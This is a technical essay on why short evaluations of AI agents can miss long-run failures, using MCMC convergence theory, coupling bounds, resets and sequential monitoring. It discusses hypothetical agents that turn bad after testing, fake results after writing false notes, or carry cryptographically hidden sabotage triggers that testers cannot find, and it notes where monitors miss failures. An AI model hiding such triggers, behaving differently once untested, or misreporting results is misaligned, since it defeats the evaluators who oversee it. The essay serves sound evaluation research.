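Brown (2026) proves in *Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions* that, under certain conditions, a wrong answer passes the R-hat check with probability tending to 1. The theorem concerns a sampler that draws every proposal from one fixed distribution Q. The sampler accepts a move from x to y with probability min(1, w(y)/w(x)), where w(x) is the ratio of the target density to the proposal density at x.

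Suppose that proposals hardly ever land in some region B, although B contains a substantial share of the target. The proof compares the sampler with an imaginary second one, using a technique called *coupling*, in which two random processes share the same random numbers:

1. Give the second sampler a different target. Outside B, its values of w are proportional to the first sampler's. Inside B, they are different, and the second sampler converges quickly.
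2. Give both samplers the same starting points, the same proposals and the same random numbers for deciding whether to accept.
3. Outside B, the ratio w(y)/w(x) is the same for both, because the constant of proportionality cancels. Both samplers therefore make the same moves until a proposal lands in B.
4. If no proposal lands in B, the two outputs are identical, and so are their R-hats. The second sampler has converged, so its R-hat is close to 1. The first has the same R-hat, but its average is the right answer for the wrong target.

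If the chains use M draws from Q in total, counting their starting points, the chance that at least one lands in B is ρ = 1 − (1 − Q(B))ᴹ. This gives

Pr(the first sampler passes with a wrong answer) ≥ Pr(the second passes) − Pr(the second is inaccurate) − ρ

Suppose four chains take 1,000 draws each, and a draw lands in B once in a million times. Then ρ is about 0.4%. If the second sampler passes 99% of the time and is inaccurate 1% of the time, the first passes with a wrong answer at least 97.6% of the time. This holds even if B contains 30% of the target. In that case, if the average score is 0.9 outside B and 0.2 inside it, every chain will average about 0.9 when the correct mean is 0.69.

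Brown gets a probability that tends to 1 by considering a sequence of problems in which the chains grow longer while ρ tends to 0. The result therefore means that R-hat is almost certain to fail when every chain almost certainly misses a region that matters, not that it usually fails. Such regions can be extremely hard to reach in high dimensions. If the proposal is a standard normal distribution and the target is the same distribution shifted by 1 in each of d dimensions, the number of iterations needed grows roughly as e^(d/2). That is about 150 for 10 dimensions and nearly 500 million for 40.

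The inequality holds for any diagnostic computed from the chains' output. Although Brown proves it for only one type of sampler, the same technique works for agents. Take the two-mode agent and an agent that is always good, and give them the same random numbers. At each step, draw one more random number, and let the two-mode agent switch if it is below 1/10,000. The two logs are identical until the first switch. In ten runs of 200 steps, the chance of at least one switch is 18%, so

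Pr(two-mode agent passes) ≥ Pr(always-good agent passes) − 18%

Any rule that approves the always-good agent 95% of the time must therefore approve the two-mode agent at least 77% of the time. Unlike agent B, the two-mode agent becomes easier to catch with more short tests, so this minimum falls.

### Triggers that tests rarely contain

A failure may depend on what the agent encounters rather than how long it runs. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) considers models that behave differently on certain trigger inputs and exactly like a safe model on all others. Triggers make up a share ε of the test inputs and a larger share δ of the deployment inputs. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car that was rarely tested in snow but whose owner drives only in a snowy region.

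Let L be the difference in average harm between triggers and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the evaluator draws m test inputs at random and uses any method to estimate the harm in deployment. For either the safe model or the unsafe one, the expected error is at least

(δL/4) · (1 − ε)ᵐ

This is again because two models can look the same. With probability at least (1 − ε)ᵐ, the test contains no trigger and both models give the same outputs. Their true levels of harm differ by at least δL, so no estimate can be close to both.

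If triggers make up one in 1,000 test inputs and half of deployment inputs, and L is 1, then the expected error after 100 test inputs is at least 11 percentage points for one of the models. With 2,996 test inputs, the evaluator has a 95% chance of seeing at least one trigger, in line with the rule of three, and the bound falls to 0.6 points. If the tests contain no triggers, as with an agent that changes at step 201, ε is zero and more tests don't reduce the bound.

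Red-teamers, who search for failures on purpose, choose each input in light of the previous answers. To show that this may not help, Srivastava scatters the triggers at random, so that any new input has the same chance ε of being one whatever the tester has learned. The expected error is then at least

(εL/4) · (1 − mε)

This bound is far weaker, about 0.02 percentage points instead of 11 with the same numbers, because triggers scattered at random are on average as rare in deployment as in testing. It therefore doesn't show that a skilled red-teamer would miss a trigger that is common in deployment.

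Srivastava shows that this can happen if someone uses cryptography to hide the trigger. A *trapdoor one-way function* f is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Suppose the model misbehaves only when its input consists of two strings, x and y, with f(y) = x. Someone with the key can find a matching y for any x, so every deployment input can be a trigger. A tester without the key would almost never find one. The proof also requires that the tester cannot compute f, because otherwise they could make a trigger by picking any y and calculating x. This is a model of sabotage, since someone with the key has to supply the deployment inputs. A bad habit that an agent picks up by accident is unlikely to be so well hidden.

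### Are real agents better behaved?

The proofs use the chain or model that is hardest for the tester, and real agents may be easier to test. Hsu and colleagues' method, for example, works for any finite reversible chain if the run is long enough. Srivastava leaves open whether choosing inputs adaptively works better on models that are not worst cases.

How much comfort this offers depends on what makes each worst case hard:

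| What makes the case hard | How likely it is in an ordinary agent |
|---|---|
| Behaviour changes after the test ends | Quite likely: memory summaries, context resets and overfull memory files may all come after step 200 |
| An unvisited mode lasts a long time | Plausible, especially if the agent can't undo its actions or stops checking its work |
| An error leaves every monitored average unchanged | An exact match is unlikely, but an approximate one is easy if the evaluator monitors only a few scores |
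| Finding the bad state means solving a hard logical problem | Unlikely to matter from ordinary starts |
| A secret key controls the trigger | Very unlikely without sabotage |

The first two cases don't require anything unusual. Asmussen and colleagues, and Lovász and Winkler, defeat the test just by making an unvisited state last longer, leaving every visited state unchanged. A false note that an agent never rereads critically could have the same effect.

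Agents that pass their tests are also a biased sample of possible agents, because developers can fix only the failures they find. Suppose an agent has ten faults that appear within 200 steps and two that appear only later. If the developer finds and fixes the first ten, 200-step tests can't detect either of the remaining two.

Clean short runs can't support the claim that real agents are better behaved, because that claim is about what happens after the test. If an evaluator thinks there is a 5% chance that an agent is B rather than A, the chance is still 5% after ten thousand clean runs of 200 steps. To lower it, the evaluator needs other evidence, such as full-length runs of similar agents or knowledge of which parts of the software change over time.

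## Conditions under which a short test supports a long-run claim

Users of MCMC can sometimes prove from how the sampler works, without using its output, that a chain will be close to its stationary distribution after a stated number of steps. *Two Approaches to the Initial Transient Problem* (Glynn, 1995) contrasts two ways to choose a warm-up period: calculating a bound on the chain's second eigenvalue, or estimating the period from an observed run. An evaluator can rarely calculate a bound like this for an existing agent, but a developer can design an agent for which the calculation is easy.

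### A minimum chance of starting afresh

A chain satisfies a *minorisation condition* if every state has at least some fixed chance of leading to the same random restart. Formally, there must be a number of steps n₀, a probability ε above zero and a distribution ν such that

Pⁿ⁰(x, ·) ≥ ε · ν(·) for every state x

It is as if the chain tossed a coin every n₀ steps. With probability ε the coin lands heads, and the chain draws its new state from ν, regardless of its past. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *The Coupling/Minorization/Drift Approach to Markov Chain Convergence Rates*, show that the distance from stationarity after n steps is then at most

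‖Pⁿ(x, ·) − π‖ ≤ (1 − ε)^⌊n/n₀⌋

The proof uses two copies of the chain that share the same coin, one starting in x and the other in a state drawn from π. The first time the coin lands heads, both copies move to the same state, and they stay together from then on. The right-hand side is the chance that every toss so far has landed tails.

In one example, a sampler places three particles in a square. One force pulls the particles towards a corner and another pushes them apart. For weak forces, the formulas give ε = 0.117 with n₀ = 1, which is enough to prove, without running the chain, that it will be within 0.01 of stationarity after 38 steps. If both forces are ten times as strong, ε falls to about 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ and the same guarantee requires 13 million steps.

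The chain may need far fewer steps, because these bounds are often loose. For a rabbit hopping around a three-by-three grid, Jiang and colleagues' basic method guarantees convergence to within 0.01 after 78 steps, and a refined version after 24. Qin and Hobert conclude in *On the limitations of single-step drift and minorization in Markov chain convergence* (2020) that a common type of bound based on minorisation is inadequate in high dimensions. Proving that some ε exists is also of little use without knowing its value. *Convergence Rates of Attractive-Repulsive MCMC Algorithms* (2020) gives a two-state chain that satisfies the condition but can converge arbitrarily slowly.

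For the two-mode agent, ε = p + q = 0.00011, and the bound falls to 1/4 after about 12,600 steps. This is close to the true mixing time of 11,700 steps, but the evaluator would have to know p and q to calculate the bound.

### Copies that meet

Biswas, Jacob and Vanetti (2019), in *Estimating Convergence of Markov chains with L-Lag Couplings*, use pairs of copies to estimate a bound from simulations. Both copies start from the same distribution, but one runs L steps ahead of the other. The program then moves them with linked random numbers, chosen so that the copies can meet exactly and stay together afterwards. If τ is the leading copy's step count when they meet, and πₜ is the chain's distribution after t steps, then

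‖πₜ − π‖ ≤ E[ max(0, ⌈(τ − L − t)/L⌉) ]

The user estimates the right-hand side by averaging over many pairs, and this average can be badly wrong if slow meetings are rare. Biswas and colleagues tested the method on a target with two equal peaks, starting every chain closer to the same peak. With a lag of one step, all of the first 1,000 pairs met quickly at that peak, which made convergence look much faster than it was. Samples of 5,000 and 10,000 pairs included some in which one chain had crossed to the other peak before the pair met, and the estimated bound was very different. A lag of 18,000 steps gave stable estimates even with 1,000 pairs.

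The two-mode agent would be just as misleading. With a lag of one step, 9,999 pairs in 10,000 start in the same mode and meet at once, while the remaining pair takes about 9,091 steps to meet. The average over all possible pairs gives the correct distance of 10/11, but a sample of 1,000 pairs has a 90% chance of containing no slow pair, in which case the estimated distance after the first step would be zero.

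Another reason couplings are hard to use on real agents is that two copies have met only when their entire states are identical, and even one different word in a memory file means they have not met. An evaluator can use the method on a simulated agent or a fitted chain, but copies of a real agent would almost never meet unless something forced their states to match.

Propp and Wilson's exact sampling method, *coupling from the past*, has a similar problem. It finds a past time from which copies starting in every possible state would all have merged by now. *Efficient Use of Exact Samples* (Murdoch and Rosenthal, 1998) explains that the state they now share is an exact draw from π. If the copies have not merged, the program starts further back and reuses the random numbers already drawn for the later steps. An agent has far too many states to start a copy in each. However, *Perfect Sampling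 for Doeblin Chains* (2014), the abstract of a talk at TIFR, an Indian research institute, notes that exact sampling is feasible when a chain satisfies Doeblin's condition, which is minorisation over all states.

### Random resets

A developer can impose that condition by resetting the agent. Suppose that at each step, with probability 1/500, the software returns the agent and its environment to a fixed starting distribution. Every state then has at least a 1/500 chance of leading to that distribution, so ε = 1/500 and n₀ = 1, whatever the agent does between resets. The distance from stationarity after n steps is at most

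(1 − 1/500)ⁿ

which falls below 1/4 after 693 steps. This holds for any agent, including one with modes that nobody has thought of.

If resets return the two-mode agent to its good mode, its long-run share of bad steps falls from 91% to about 5%. With r for the reset probability,

π(bad) = (1 − r)p / (1 − (1 − r)(1 − p − q)) = 4.7%

Fast mixing does not guarantee good behaviour. An agent that switched to the bad mode with probability 1/10 per step would also mix within 693 steps, and it would be bad about 98% of the time. The evaluator still has to measure the share of bad steps, but resets make this possible with short runs.

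In the long run, the chance that the last reset happened exactly k steps ago is r(1 − r)ᵏ. The evaluator can draw k at random from this distribution, run a fresh agent for k steps and record its mode. The recorded mode is an exact draw from the deployed agent's stationary distribution. Each draw takes 499 steps on average, so 1,000 draws take about half a million steps. They would estimate the two-mode agent's 4.7% with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. Stopping every test at 200 steps would bias the estimate, because about two-thirds of deployed steps come at least 200 steps after the last reset.

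### Fixed resets and deadline claims

Random resets are less suitable for a deadline claim, because a 100,000-step deployment has about a 38% chance of including a stretch of at least 3,000 steps without one. If the developer instead resets the agent every 500 steps, the deployment consists of 200 episodes, none longer than 500 steps. With θ for the chance of a failure in one episode,

Pr(at least one failure in the deployment) ≤ 200θ

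If 12,000 test episodes produce no failures, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.025% on θ, the probability of failure per episode. At that bound, the deployment's chance of failure is about 5%.

The test takes six million steps, about as many as testing the constant-rate claim, but it requires no assumption about how the risk changes within an episode. An agent whose failures all come between steps 400 and 500 is no harder to catch than one that fails at a steady rate. Agent B, which always misbehaves from step 201, would fail the first test. The 59 full-length runs described earlier have the same advantages, but each would take twelve or thirteen days at Kimi K2.6's pace. A 500-step episode would take about an hour and a half, and the evaluator could run thousands at once.

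It can be hard to tell from logs whether an agent's risk of error is constant. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on synthetic tasks and found that average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Mittal interprets this as a rising risk of error. But the agents rarely recovered from a mistake, so a constant risk of a first mistake could produce the same decline. With fixed resets, the evaluator doesn't have to decide between these explanations.

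Resets can also lower or raise the risk itself. The table gives the chance of at least one failure in 100,000 steps for three agents from earlier sections, assuming each reset is complete.

| Agent | No resets | Reset every 500 steps | Reset every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-mode agent | 99.995% | 99.995% | 99.995% |
| Agent that writes a false note and later fakes results | 99.995% | 88% | 38% |
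| Agent that chooses a bad plan at the start of 10% of runs | 10% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Resets help the agent with the false note because they often erase the note before it does harm. They give the agent with the bad plan 200 or 1,000 chances to choose badly instead of one. For the two-mode agent, resets every 500 steps reduce the average share of bad steps to about 2.5%, but they don't make a first failure less likely. About 585 of its 12,000 test episodes would contain a failure, so the evaluator would correctly reject the deadline claim.

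Results from agents that work in scheduled episodes are also mixed. In *ReLiveGym*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents jobs lasting several simulated weeks, such as watching the news for events that would move a market. Some agents worked in one continuous loop and chose how long to sleep, while others worked in short episodes on a schedule. The scheduled agents did much better on two browser tasks, where the continuous agents sometimes skipped entire days. They did worse on a forecasting task because they woke more often and kept pushing their forecasts towards certainty. The scheduled agents could edit their own schedules and attach notes to them, so the episodes were not complete resets.

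### What a reset has to clear

Minorisation must hold for the whole state, so the 693-step guarantee no longer holds if a reset clears the context window but leaves a memory file that affects later behaviour. Suppose only one reset in ten is complete, and the other nine leave the two-mode agent in whichever mode it was in. Then ε falls to 1/5,000, the guarantee lengthens from 693 to 6,931 steps, and the long-run share of bad steps rises from 4.7% to about 32%. If no reset clears the bad mode, the share returns to 91%.

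*Is this machine playing?* shows how much agents can retain through notes. Each hourly restart also reset the agents' simulated island but kept their files. After 30 hours, the 13 main agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point in a one-hour test, compared with 3.5 for agents without this experience. When the researchers deleted one technique from an agent's files, it built an average of two towers, down from six.

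False beliefs also persisted in the agents' notes. One agent's notes wrongly stated that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them, and it built significantly taller towers after the researchers deleted that note. Another agent found and corrected a false note by itself. An evaluator could not treat the 30 hours as 30 independent episodes, because earlier work affected later behaviour, as it did for Froger and colleagues' agents.

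A developer cannot reset everything an agent affects. If an agent promises a customer a refund in episode 12, the customer may write back in episode 30, when the agent no longer has any record of the promise. None of the fresh tests included this situation. A developer can reduce the problem by holding outgoing messages for review, but people will still react to the ones that are sent.

Shortening an agent's context is not a reset either. According to *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), it can silently erase constraints. It can also make the agent less capable. In Mittal's experiments, each doubling of task length reduced the log-odds of success by 0.69 with a shortened history and by 0.44 with the full one. Resets are therefore safer between tasks than in the middle of one. Even resetting between tasks may be impractical when the tasks are connected, as in the data analysis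 in *LongDS-Bench*, where requests depended on results from an average of 11.3 turns earlier.

If some information has to carry over, the developer can at least limit it. *AgenticSTS* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) builds a new message of limited size from selected records for every decision, instead of adding to a growing transcript. This makes it easier to see what carries over. If only three yes-or-no facts pass from one episode to the next, an evaluator could test all eight possible combinations. Running 12,000 episodes from each would take 96,000 episodes, or 48 million steps, so testing even a small memory can require a lot of computation.

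### Extending the horizon in stages

When resets would destroy the work, an evaluator can lengthen the runs gradually. For example, the evaluator could start 59 independent runs and pause them for review after 200 steps, then after 400, 800 and so on up to 100,000. Each run resumes where it stopped, so the full plan takes 5.9 million steps, the same as running without pauses. OpenAI recommends that evaluations match the length of real deployments, and it restored only limited access to its long-running model after pausing it.

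This plan usually catches frequent failures early. With the two-mode agent, there is a 99% chance that at least one run will have switched to the bad mode by step 800. The evaluator would have used at most 47,200 steps by then, less than 1% of the full amount.

If none of the 59 runs has failed by a given stage, the 95% upper bound on the chance of failing by then is about 5%. For a run twice as long, the bound would be about 10% if the hazard is constant and 19% if it rises in proportion to the step number. Doubling the length is a much smaller extrapolation than going from 200 steps to 100,000, but it still depends on the hazard changing smoothly. If the agent's memory file outgrows its context window at step 50,000, all the runs could pass every review up to step 25,600 and then fail before the next one.

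Staging can ensure that such a failure happens under supervision, but it cannot predict the failure. Supervisors might, for example, block deletions during the early stages. Evidence from those stages would then apply only to an agent that cannot delete anything, so the evaluator would have to test again before allowing deletions.

### Monitoring that allows repeated looks

Checking results repeatedly makes ordinary 95% confidence intervals unreliable, because each is valid for one sample size chosen in advance. With ten evenly spaced looks at a growing sample, the chance that at least one interval misses the true average is about 19%. Someone who checks a dashboard every day and stops when the interval looks favourable can easily be misled.

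A *confidence sequence* solves this problem. It is a series of intervals CIₜ that, with probability at least 95%, all contain the quantity being estimated:

Pr(θₜ is in CIₜ for every t) ≥ 0.95

With a confidence sequence, the evaluator can check the results after every observation and stop at any time. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, construct sequences that stay less than twice as wide as ordinary confidence intervals over a large range of sample sizes. Their method doesn't require independent observations or a constant average. But if the failure rate changes, the interval estimates θₜ, the average rate so far, and doesn't forecast later rates.

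Intervals can be narrower if the evaluator sets a limit on how long they will keep checking the results. *Confidence Horizons* (Mathis and Waudby-Smith, 2026) constructs intervals that are valid at every check between a starting sample size and a chosen multiple of it. It also connects these intervals to older methods for a few planned checks, which suit staged testing. However, the intervals rely on large samples and an estimated standard deviation. If there are no failures yet, that estimate is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, wrongly suggesting that failure is impossible. The intervals are therefore better suited to scores such as task quality than to rare failures.

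For rare failures, an evaluator can use *Ville's inequality*, which *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes as the formal guarantee behind this kind of monitoring. Suppose a nonnegative quantity M starts at 1 and is never expected to grow if some hypothesis is true. Then, if the hypothesis is true, the chance that M ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%.

To check that no more than one episode in 4,000 fails, the evaluator could compare that rate with a rate of one in 400. Each failure multiplies the likelihood ratio M by 10, and each clean episode multiplies it by (1 − 0.0025)/(1 − 0.00025), or about 0.99775. A second failure within roughly the first 700 episodes would bring M to at least 20 and trigger an alarm. If the failure rate never exceeds one in 4,000, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

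This monitor reacts slowly to late changes. After 2,000 episodes without a failure, M is only about 0.011, so an alarm would require four failures in quick succession. The evaluator can restart M at regular intervals to detect changes sooner, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a change-point problem, where the aim is to detect a change quickly without too many false alarms.

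Other monitors look for signs of failure within a single run. *E-valuator* (2025) uses scores from a verifier, a program that judges the agent's progress after each step. It computes how much more likely the scores so far would be in an unsuccessful run than in a successful one, and raises an alarm when this ratio is high enough. The method's exact guarantee limits only false alarms, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would meet it and miss every failure. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) points out that the user has to estimate the ratio from past runs, which weakens the guarantee.

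All these methods count only detected failures. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) studies silent failures in a personal-assistant agent in continuous use. If a monitor detects half of all failing episodes, 12,000 episodes without an alarm give an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.05% per episode instead of 0.025%. The bound on the chance of at least one failure in a 200-episode deployment then rises from about 5% to nearly 10%.

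### A worked statement of results

Suppose a software company wants an agent to fix reported bugs. The agent works on each bug in a separate 500-step episode, and its fixes go to a human reviewer and do not affect its later episodes. In 12,000 test episodes, the agent never reported that a test had passed when it had not run that test. The evaluator could state the result as follows.

| Part | Statement |
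|---|---|
| Claim | The agent completes its deployment without reporting that a test passed when it had not run that test. |
| Horizon | 100,000 steps, in 200 episodes of 500 steps. |
| Starts | Every episode starts with an empty memory, a fresh copy of the code and a bug drawn at random from the company's reports. |
| Evidence | 12,000 independent test episodes of 500 steps, with no failures. A program compared every report with the test logs. |
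| Bound | With 95% confidence, the chance of failure is at most 0.025% per episode and 5% over the deployment. |
| Assumptions | Resets clear everything that could affect a later episode. Deployment bugs come from the same distribution as the test bugs. The agent behaves the same way in tests and in deployment. The program that checks the logs misses no failures. |
| Expiry conditions | The bound lapses if the company changes the model, tools, instructions or reset procedure, assigns a new kind of work, lets information pass between episodes or allows more than 500 steps. It also lapses if the deployment monitor's M reaches 20. |
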